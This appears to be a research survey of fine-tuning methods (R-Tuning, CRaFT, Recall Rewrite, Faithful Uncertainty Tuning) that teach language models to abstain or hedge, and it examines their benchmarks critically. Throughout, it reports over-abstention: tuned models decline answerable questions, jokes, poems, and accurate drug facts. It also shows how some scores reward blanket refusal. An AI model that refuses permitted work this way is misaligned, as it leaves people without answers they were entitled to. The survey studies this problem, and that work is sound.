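On short trivia questions, "I don't know" labels teach a model when to abstain if they are attached to questions it can't answer, but not if they are assigned at random, as in Kang and colleagues' control. Applying this to a full training set requires a way to find what the model doesn't know. Relabeling means testing the model on every training question and marking the ones it gets wrong. Rewriting means checking each example answer claim by claim and removing what the base model can't recall. Both methods usually reduce the number of false statements a model makes, but they can also reduce the number of true ones, and some published scores don't reflect this loss.

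### Marking the questions a model gets wrong

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a relabeling recipe that later studies use as a baseline:

1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set once.
2. Put a question in the "certain" set if the model's answer matches the answer key, and in the "uncertain" set if it doesn't.
3. After the correct answer to each question, add a follow-up that asks whether the model is sure. Complete it with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
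4. Fine-tune on the result, computing the loss on the answer and the statement of certainty.

The uncertain examples keep their correct answers. If the small regional hospital's opening date is outside the model's knowledge, the training example still gives 1911, followed by "I am unsure". This trains the model to state a date it hasn't learned and then express doubt about it.

A variant called R-Tuning-R replaces the answers in the uncertain set with one of 16 ways of saying that the answer is unknown. Another, R-Tuning-U, needs no answer key. It asks each question ten times and computes the entropy of the answers,

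$$u = -\sum_{a} p(a)\,\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer $a$. A model that says 1911 eight times and 1912 twice has an entropy of 0.50, and one that gives ten different years has an entropy of 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure". This always marks half the dataset, however much the model knows, and it marks a question as "sure" if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

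Zhang and colleagues scored the main version by average precision. They sorted the answers from most to least confident, computed the accuracy of the answers above each possible cutoff, and averaged the results. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, R-Tuning scored 68.9 on MMLU topics it had trained on, against 51.9 for ordinary SFT. On new topics from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, it scored 77.3 against 64.1. With the 7-billion-parameter model, however, R-Tuning did worse than ordinary SFT on the new ParaRel topics, scoring 74.6 against 78.1. Average precision reflects plain accuracy as well as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since even a random ordering scores about as high as the share of answers that are right.

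R-Tuning-U did better in all twelve comparisons than a method that fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, asks it each test question ten times, and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. A single trained statement of certainty can evidently do at least as well as ten samples, with much less computation. R-Tuning-U may have done better partly because it grades confidence more finely, since ten samples allow only a few levels of confidence and leave many questions tied.

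R-Tuning also seemed to work on questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives in the wild. On three sets of these questions, the 13-billion-parameter model declined 96% to 98% after R-Tuning and 2% to 12% after ordinary SFT. But the sets contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

### The cost in correct answers

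The results for R-Tuning-R show what abstention costs. Zhang and colleagues report the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions it got right. These are the figures for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Ordinary SFT: right / wrong | R-Tuning-R: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics | 66.5% / 33.5% | 38.3% / 5.7% / 56.0% |
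| ParaRel, new topics | 41.8% / 58.2% | 23.0% / 7.2% / 69.8% |
| MMLU, trained topics | 43.0% / 57.0% | 24.4% / 18.1% / 57.5% |
| MMLU, new topics | 51.2% / 48.8% | 32.5% / 15.8% / 51.7% |

On the ParaRel topics it was trained on, R-Tuning-R was 87% accurate when it answered. It avoided about five-sixths of the errors that ordinary SFT made, but gave only about three-fifths as many right answers.

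Before training, the base model got 41.5% of these questions right. R-Tuning-R answered 44.0% of them, close to the share that its labels would have marked as known. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy to 66.5%, so R-Tuning-R probably declined some questions that the model could have learned to answer correctly during the same training.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces over-abstention to two conflicts in the labels. One arises when similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose the model correctly answers whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril but gets the same question wrong for ramipril, a drug of the same class. The lisinopril question keeps its answer, and the ramipril question is labeled "I don't know". If the network represents the two questions in nearly the same way, it can't easily satisfy both labels and may learn to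 abstain on both. The researchers compared the model's internal vectors and found that many "I don't know" examples were very similar to examples that kept their answers.

Some researchers argue that correctness can change abruptly between similar questions, while the model's certainty changes smoothly. Because a question doesn't contain its answer, the network can represent two questions similarly and produce the same spread of guesses for both, even if the top guess is right for only one. Certainty measures this spread, so training labels based on both correctness and certainty conflict less often than labels based on correctness alone.

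The other conflict arises because the labels are based on what the model could answer before training, and training changes that. The team briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU questions it already answered accurately and confidently. The probability it gave the right answer then rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. An "I don't know" label on one of these questions may teach the model to abstain even though it has become able to answer.

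Their remedy, called CRaFT, tries to avoid both conflicts:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the questions with the highest correctness and certainty, then test the copy on the whole set.
3. Discard any question the model failed at first but on which the copy improved.
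4. Among the questions the model answered well, keep the answers to those with the highest certainty. Among the remaining failures, mark those with the lowest certainty as "I don't know". Discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the original model on this smaller, cleaner set.

The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct suggest that CRaFT reduces errors more than it reduces over-abstention:

| Right / wrong / abstained | MMLU | TriviaQA |
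|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 66.8% / 33.1% / about 0% | 66.8% / 33.2% / 0% |
| Relabeling by correctness alone | 63.9% / 21.6% / 14.5% | 45.4% / 13.2% / 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% / 9.6% / 37.1% | 43.5% / 10.9% / 45.6% |

CRaFT gave fewer right answers than plain relabeling on both tests, and abstained more. Zhu and colleagues still count it as an improvement because of how they weigh errors. If $c$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong answers after tuning, and $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the shares before, their score works out to

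$$\text{THS} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}.$$

On MMLU, $c_0/w_0$ is about 2, so each wrong answer cancels about two right ones. CRaFT scores 34.0 and plain relabeling 20.4. The formula usefully gives zero to a model that abstains at random, since it loses right and wrong answers in equal proportion, and to one that abstains on everything. But the penalty for an error depends on the starting model's accuracy, not on the stakes, so a wrong drug dose is penalized no more than a wrong film title.

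The training data may limit CRaFT in two ways. Four out of five examples in both methods were "I don't know", which could encourage over-abstention however good the labels are. When choosing which questions to mark "I don't know", CRaFT also gives priority to those the model gets wrong with low certainty. The model therefore sees few examples of abstaining where it is confidently wrong, and readers are least likely to catch those errors.

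### Abstaining when a search finds nothing useful

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and the search can return irrelevant pages. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of relabeling when this happens. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on short factual questions and measured over-abstention, the share of questions the model declined but should have been able to answer from its own knowledge.

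One study compared R-Tuning, which uses "I don't know" as the target for questions the model can't answer, with a method that adds irrelevant documents to the training prompts. In the second method, the target is the correct answer if the model knows it without the documents, and "I don't know" if it doesn't. This can teach the model to ignore irrelevant documents and rely on what it knows.

| Over-abstention | Untuned | R-Tuning | Training with irrelevant documents |
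|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% |
| Ten irrelevant documents | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| One relevant and nine irrelevant documents | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents made even the untuned model decline over a third of the questions it should have answered, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Training with irrelevant documents helped, but it made the model abstain more often when one of the documents contained the answer, perhaps because the model had learned to ignore documents in general.

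Other versions of the training always used a correct answer as the target. With ten irrelevant documents, the models from two of these versions never abstained, so they had no over-abstention, but they answered 57% and 60% of the questions wrong. A low over-abstention rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the error rate.

### Removing claims instead of whole answers

A long answer about two drugs might contain fifteen facts that are within the base model's knowledge and two that are not. Replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" would discard the fifteen, so rewriting methods instead try to limit the training answer to claims that the base model can support.

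Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four such methods on the same training set:

| Method | Starting text | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | An answer from the base model | Nothing |
| Evidence Rewrite | A longer answer from the base model | Claims that Wikipedia passages don't support |
| UNIT-cut | The original example answer | Claims with high uncertainty, judged from token probabilities |
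| Recall Rewrite | The original example answer | Claims the base model can't recall when questioned |

In the pilot experiment that led to *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write short biographies. On its own, the model got 39.1% of the facts right, compared with 55.4% when it had a search tool. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on its own unaided biographies and another on the more accurate ones written with search. The first copy scored 37.9% and the second 35.7%, so more accurate training text produced a slightly less accurate model. The gap was much larger with direct preference optimization (DPO). Training the model to prefer the search-based biographies to its own lowered accuracy to 23.5%, while training it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies raised accuracy to 41.6%.

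The full method first asks a model whether each instruction needs a factual answer. If it does, the base model uses five similar examples as a guide to write ten new answers, which replace the human one. Creative and other non-factual prompts keep their human answers. A round of DPO then rewards factual accuracy separately from helpfulness. Lin and colleagues found that the two stages together raised Llama 2 70B's factual accuracy on biographies by 5.6 points over the standard recipe. That figure doesn't show how much SFT contributed on its own.

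A base model's answers are an imperfect guide to its knowledge because they can include made-up claims. Evidence Rewrite adds a fact-check to remove those claims, but it still loses any knowledge that the answers don't include.

*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNIT-cut, which removes claims the base model is uncertain about from the example answers. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims, and a formula uses the base model's token probabilities to score its uncertainty about each one. The method removes roughly the most uncertain quarter of the claims, and GPT-4o joins the rest into a new answer. This made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful about people and other subjects absent from its training data, but GPT-4o judged its answers less helpful, even when instructed to disregard truthfulness.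 Adding the LIMA examples made the model's answers less truthful but more helpful. One LIMA answer cites a 2009 paper on the movement of brain cells, a detail that few base models could be expected to know.

Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the whole answer and adding a list of the uncertain claims at the end. This kept the answer helpful, but the list was a poor guide to errors. They averaged the share of false claims that the list included and the share of true claims that it left out, and got between 50% and 55%, where 50% is chance. The best possible cutoff on the uncertainty scores would have raised this to only about 62%. Readers can also easily miss a warning at the end.

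### Recall Rewrite on a medical answer

Recall Rewrite tests knowledge by questioning the base model, much as an examiner would. For each factual claim in an example answer, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) writes five differently worded questions. The base model answers each one twice, and GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of supporting and contradicting answers to question $j$. The claim counts as known if

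$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2.$$

At least two of the five questions must produce a supporting answer, and no more than two may produce a contradicting one. The same question can count toward both totals. The rule requires two supporting questions because a single question might give the answer away, and it allows two contradictions because a vague question can have several valid answers.

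Suppose someone who takes lisinopril asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the training set contains this reply: "Check with your pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril. The two together can harm the kidneys. That danger is greater if you also take a diuretic, and greatest in the first 30 days."

The opening advice isn't a factual claim, so it stays without a test. The other claims might turn out as follows:

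| Claim | Questions with a supporting answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| It can weaken the effect of lisinopril | 4 | 2 | Keep |
| The two together can harm the kidneys | 3 | 1 | Keep |
| A diuretic adds to the danger | 1 | 0 | Remove |
| The danger is greatest in the first 30 days | 2 | 4 | Remove |

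For the diuretic claim, the base model mentioned diuretics once and otherwise generated text about age and dehydration, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim. For the last claim, it sometimes gave 30 days but more often gave other periods.

GPT-5 mini then writes the new training answer: "Check with your pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the effect of lisinopril. The two together can harm the kidneys." If too little information had remained to answer the question, it would have written "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

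The base model can support everything in the new answer, but the answer omits an important warning without saying so. A patient who takes a diuretic would have no reason to ask about it. Omissions were already the main danger in the NOHARM tests, and this kind of training could cause more of them. Developers of medical chatbots might keep such warnings in the training data or have the chatbot look them up.

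The rule is also strict about partial knowledge. Suppose each of the ten answers independently has the same chance of supporting the claim and otherwise contradicts it. If that chance is 50%, the claim passes only about 10% of the time. At 80% it passes 75% of the time, and at 90% it passes 95% of the time. So the rule usually removes a fact that the model half knows, although keeping it with a "possibly" would reflect the model's knowledge more accurately than leaving it out.

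Becker and colleagues ran the procedure on 3,467 example answers from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, with Qwen 3 4B as the base model. The answers contained 64,301 claims. Of these, 62% depended on factual knowledge, and the base model recalled 79.4% of that subset. GPT-5 mini turned 302 answers into abstentions. The whole run cost $44.

Some of the removed claims were true. One was that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the method removed the correct figure. This is intended, because the method checks claims against the base model's answers and not against the facts.

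Other removals were mistakes. About a fifth of the discarded claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers supported them. Seven of the 302 abstentions replaced answers even though the test had removed nothing from them, including the solution to a logic puzzle about pizza.

### Fewer false claims and fewer answers

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split the biographies into claims, and GPT-4o mini checked the claims against Wikipedia. The last column is FActScore, the average share of supported claims per biography, with each abstention counted as 100%.

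| Training data | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME didn't help here. UNIT-cut raised the share of supported claims by nine points and kept almost all the true ones. Recall Rewrite raised that share by twenty points, but the model trained with it declined to write about half the people and produced about half as many true claims.

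The FActScore column makes Recall Rewrite look much better than this because each abstention counts as 100%. A model that answered every request with "I cannot answer" would therefore get a perfect score. Recall Rewrite abstained on 252 of the 500 biographies, which accounts for 50.4 of its 76.4 points. The 248 biographies it did write average about 52%.

A model can raise its share of supported claims by declining the hardest cases, because the share excludes abstentions. It is fairer to compare the ordinary SFT and Recall Rewrite models on the 248 people that both wrote about. For those people, ordinary SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 48.5% of its claims were true. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or about 56% true. Of the twenty-point gain, about twelve points came from skipping people who were harder to write about and about eight from writing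 more accurate biographies.

The same figures give a rough estimate of what each change cost:

| Change from ordinary SFT | True claims lost | False claims avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on 252 people | about 1,400 | about 5,100 |
| Saying less about the other 248 | about 1,100 | about 1,900 |

Abstention offered the better trade-off, avoiding between three and four false claims for each true one it lost. The Recall Rewrite model declined to write about 248 people whom the ordinary SFT model had written about. For 224 of them, under 40% of the claims in the ordinary model's biography were true. One of these biographies described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish pop singer.

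Abstention was less accurate on a second test of 500 subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography. The Recall Rewrite model declined to answer about 55 of them, including eight on which at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. One was Lovenox, a common drug for preventing and treating blood clots. The ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, and all of them were correct.

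The model also declined requests that need no facts. On a test of following formatting instructions, it declined 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. Its training data had included abstentions on a few such requests, among them "Tell me a funny joke!" This seems easy to fix, since a developer could bar the rewriter from abstaining on creative prompts or on answers from which no claims were removed.

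Whether the gains come from knowledge-matched data or just from the abstentions is a harder question. To test this, the team built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 abstentions. They varied only which factual claims stayed in the other answers:

| Factual claims kept in training answers | Abstentions on 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Known claims only | 214 | 51.8% |
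| Half known, half unknown | 13 | 39.5% |
| Unknown claims only | 4 | 39.1% |

When the ordinary answers also contain facts the model doesn't know, whether the model knows the facts in an example poorly predicts whether that example is an abstention, much as with random labels. The number of claims per answer also varied, from 16.5 in the first set to 12.6 in the last, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference in abstention.

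Much of Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies also depends on the number of abstention examples in its training data. When the team reduced these from 302 to 100 and kept the same rule for removing claims, the model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252. The share of supported claims fell to 43.9%, with 2,989 supported claims in total. UNIT-cut had a slightly higher share of supported claims and a much higher total.

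More extensive training can achieve similar caution while losing fewer supported claims. Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B abstained on 243 biographies, almost as many as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims, 60.5% of its total. The comparison isn't controlled, since Alibaba used more data and more stages of training, but it shows that a model of this size can abstain often and still make many true claims when it answers.

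### When the prompt stops asking for honesty

A model may learn to abstain only when the prompt invites it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable in half the training prompts. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

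The paper calls this model "fine-tuned", but it was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that SFT would fail in the same way. Unlike reinforcement learning, SFT doesn't depend on the model already writing "I don't know" sometimes, because a developer can put the phrase directly into examples with ordinary prompts. The Recall Rewrite model learned from such examples, and it abstained on plain requests such as "Tell me a bio of Maja Jager."

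If every "I don't know" in the SFT data follows an instruction to admit ignorance, the model can still learn to rely on that instruction to abstain. The main version of R-Tuning has a similar dependence by design, because the model states its certainty after a fixed follow-up question. A user who doesn't know to ask that question sees only the answer.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt. That may be enough for a company that controls its own chatbot. But anyone can replace the system prompt of an open model, and the model may then go back to guessing.

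## Teaching hedges that match the model's own beliefs

Suppose a model is asked when a hospital opened and answers 1911 in 60% of its samples. If it writes "It likely opened in 1911," the reader gets both its best guess and its doubt. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to choose such hedges based on how much its own answers vary, without using the correct answers. The evidence that these hedges help readers make better decisions is weaker than the evidence that models can learn them.

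Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors by abstaining. On factual questions, published AUROCs mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28%. They conclude that models should hedge uncertain answers rather than withhold them. They also propose counting an error as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging its wrong answers, without getting any more answers right.

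### Faithfulness and how to score it

Faithfulness is agreement between how sure an answer sounds and how consistently the model gives that answer when sampled again. "Belief" is shorthand for how the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Calibration compares confidence with the truth, so a model can be faithful without being calibrated, or calibrated without being faithful. If a model produces a popular myth in every sample and words it as certain, it is perfectly faithful but wrong. A model that attaches "70% sure" to every answer is calibrated if 70% of its answers are correct, but it understates its belief on any question where it gives the same answer in every sample.

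A faithful hedge therefore indicates whether the model would probably answer differently if asked again. It is a good guide to accuracy only if the model also repeats answers with the same meaning about as often as those answers are correct, as most base models do. Developers can instead train the model's stated confidence to match whether its answers are correct, but they need to know the correct answers to do so.

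The usual score comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For each claim $a$ in an answer, they sample $k = 20$ more answers to the same question. The model's confidence is the share of those that do not contradict the claim:

$$C(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ contradicts } a_i].$$

Decisiveness, $D(a)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim judging only by the wording of the answer. The faithfulness of a whole answer with a set of claims $A$ is

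$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} |D(a) - C(a)|.$$

If 8 of the 20 new answers contradict 1911, $C$ is 0.6. A flat "It opened in 1911" has a decisiveness of 1, so $F$ is 0.6. If readers take "likely" to mean 65%, the hedged version has an $F$ of 0.95. Vague claims get high confidence under this definition, since "early in the twentieth century" contradicts neither 1911 nor 1908.

A plain average of $F$ would favor consistent models. When a model always sounds certain, $F$ equals $C$, so its average faithfulness is its average confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average $F$ within each bin, and average the ten results. They call this conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, for a cMFG of 0.5.

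The cMFG for wording unrelated to belief depends on the wording, though researchers usually treat it as 0.5. A model that made every answer sound 50% likely would score between 0.55 and 0.95 in each bin and have a cMFG of 0.75, even though its hedges would not distinguish one answer from another. A cMFG below about 0.75 is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model's hedges follow its beliefs.

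In the 2024 tests, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They never hedged, even when their sampled answers to a question disagreed. When the prompt asked them to hedge if unsure, the best score rose to 0.70, but decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

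Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train the hedges into the model. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each training question, drawing each token from the model's unaltered probabilities.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Look up the hedge for that level of confidence in a table.
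4. Add the hedge to the answer. In one version, a second language model weaves it into the sentence. In the other, software appends a stock phrase such as "It is likely."
5. Fine-tune the model on all the hedged answers with the ordinary SFT loss.

The table draws on a meta-analysis of how people interpret probability words:

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
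| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain |

In an invented example, six of ten samples date the hospital to 1911, two to 1912, one to 1908 and one to 1921. Each answer's confidence is based on its agreement with the other nine samples, because counting its agreement with itself would inflate the figure.

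| Year | Samples | Confidence | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 6 | 5/9, or 0.56 | It is likely that the hospital opened in 1911. |
| 1912 | 2 | 1/9, or 0.11 | It is almost impossible that the hospital opened in 1912. |
| 1908 | 1 | 0 | It is impossible that the hospital opened in 1908. |
| 1921 | 1 | 0 | It is impossible that the hospital opened in 1921. |

The training data includes the three less common years because the model lowers its SFT loss by matching the frequencies in its training data. Training only on the 1911 sentences would push the model toward giving 1911 every time. Its confidence in that year would rise to nearly 1, and "likely" would no longer describe it. With all ten sentences in the data, 1911 still makes up 60% of the answers, and the model can lower its loss without changing how often it gives each year.

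Eikema and colleagues give a short proof of this. Let $f$ be the procedure that adds the hedge and $n$ a function that extracts the content of a response, here the year. Adding a hedge doesn't change the year, so $n(f(y)) = n(y)$ for every response $y$, and the hedged and unhedged responses therefore have the same distribution over years. The proof applies to an ideal training set. In practice, the team balanced the data across ten confidence levels, which probably changed the proportions somewhat, and a fine-tuned model reproduces its training data only approximately.

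To check whether tuning had changed the model's answers, they grouped samples from the original and tuned models by meaning and compared how often each answer appeared. The two distributions were similar. The version with appended hedges changed the answers less than asking the original model to hedge did.

### What the tuning changed

The team trained on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions that includes many obscure people and works. The starting models had been through SFT but no preference or reinforcement learning. Each cell gives cMFG and then accuracy for OLMo 2 13B:

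| | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.52 / 23.6% | 0.53 / 44.7% | 0.53 / 66.1% |
| Untuned, asked to hedge | 0.58 / 24.9% | 0.60 / 48.0% | 0.59 / 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.78 / 21.9% | 0.76 / 41.4% | 0.77 / 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge appended | 0.73 / 23.1% | 0.74 / 41.1% | 0.74 / 64.9% |

The gains carried over to the two datasets the model had not trained on, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points. The woven version also raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from 0.53 to 0.79 and that of Tülu 3 8B from 0.52 to 0.71.

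These scores are close to the 0.75 that a constant "50% likely" would earn, so the answers themselves are better evidence of improvement. The tuned model used all nine hedges and varied them between answers to the same question. In samples for one question about a film's director, it called Woody Allen "very likely" or "certain" and a stray alternative "almost impossible". Still, a correlation between wording and confidence would measure the improvement more clearly than cMFG does.

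A bigger problem is that some hedges sound like confident denials. Of the tuned model's PopQA answers, 34% used "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". The model had reason for doubt, since it got fewer than a quarter of the questions right. But "It is impossible that the hospital opened in 1908" seems to rule out 1908, when the model has only guessed that year from many candidates. This confusion could be dangerous in medicine, where a patient who reads "It is impossible that this drug raises blood pressure" would conclude that the drug is safe. "This is a guess" would express the same confidence more accurately.

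The accuracy figures don't show this problem because Eikema and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the right name anywhere, even in a sentence calling that name "impossible". Developers can choose other hedges, though. A second set, running from "highly improbable" to "definite", produced a cMFG of 0.80.

Placing the hedge first can also affect which answer the model gives. Suppose three of ten samples agree and the other seven all differ. Seven training sentences then begin "It is impossible" and three begin "It is unlikely". A model that always picks the most probable next word would open with "It is impossible" and continue with one of the rare answers, even though the answer shared by three samples is more common. Appending the hedge avoids this because the model chooses its answer first. However, the woven version was more accurate than the appended one on two of the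 three datasets.

Like "I don't know" labels, the hedges can become outdated as training changes what the model knows. FUT limits the problem by keeping the answers nearly the same, but later training could still make the model more consistent without updating its hedges. A model might also learn a shortcut that happens to work on the training questions, such as hedging whenever a name is rare.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a related method and directly measured how well the model's stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 hard factual questions, converted how much each set of answers varied into one of five confidence levels, and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on sentences worded to match. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of the confidence the model expressed in words rose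 from 0.50 to 0.73. On unseen questions from SimpleQA, the source of its training data, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

Other models wrote the training sentences using the answer key. If Qwen3 favored 1908 for the hospital, its training sentence would still give 1911, the year in the answer key, with a hedge based on how much Qwen3's own answers varied. Unlike FUT, which trains a model to comment on answers it already gives, this method can also teach the model unfamiliar facts.

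### Whether readers take hedges as intended

The faithfulness scores for FUT depend on GPT-5, the judge, which rated decisiveness using examples from the same table that supplied the hedges. A score of 0.78 therefore measures agreement with that table. The answers' faithfulness for a particular reader depends on what that reader takes "likely" to mean.

People disagree about how much confidence a hedge expresses. Tao and colleagues give the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which one reader could reasonably take as 30% confidence and another as 70%. If the model's confidence is 0.7, the sentence is perfectly faithful for the second reader, but its faithfulness score $F$ is only 0.6 for the first.

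Similar phrases can also have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
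| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Changing "pretty sure" to "pretty confident" raised reliance by 32 points, although most writers would treat the two phrases as equivalent. Someone can believe an answer is 40% likely to be right and still reject it, so reliance isn't the same as perceived probability. But the table suggests that developers can't choose hedges by dictionary meaning alone.

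Tao and colleagues built a larger dataset by collecting five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences that language models had written at different levels of confidence. They discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000. They then kept only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as giving a refusal 100% confidence. Others may have been honest disagreement, so the final dataset probably overstates how much readers agree.

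The team trained a small model to convert wording into a number, using ratings of sentences outside this final set. The model's typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5 was off by about 17 points when prompted with Yona, Aharoni and Geva's method for scoring decisiveness. The comparison favors the small model because it learned from ratings filtered the same way as the test data, but the gap still suggests that published faithfulness scores depend considerably on the judge.

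A range would represent a hedge better than a single number. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence, so "I believe" can cover a wide range and "certain" a narrow one. But the distributions come from a group of language models, whose interpretations may not differ in the same ways as people's.

Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 13B to predict its confidence as a number, its cMFG on PopQA was 0.81, slightly higher than that of the version that expressed confidence in words. An app could then translate the number into words that a particular user would interpret correctly.

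### Whether hedges improve decisions

Readers respond to hedges. In experiments with 301 people, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. At telling right answers from wrong ones, their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, so the text lacked most of the information about errors that was in the models' probabilities.

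The team then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in an answer when the opening expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge at the start of a long answer may therefore lose some of its effect.

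To estimate the benefit of matched hedges, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than ratings made with the usual explanations.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A hedge can prompt people to look further, but that helps only if they can find a better answer. These participants lacked specialist knowledge and had no way to find one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

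Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of those groups, half the answers began with a hedge.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
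| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" or similar | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" or similar | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

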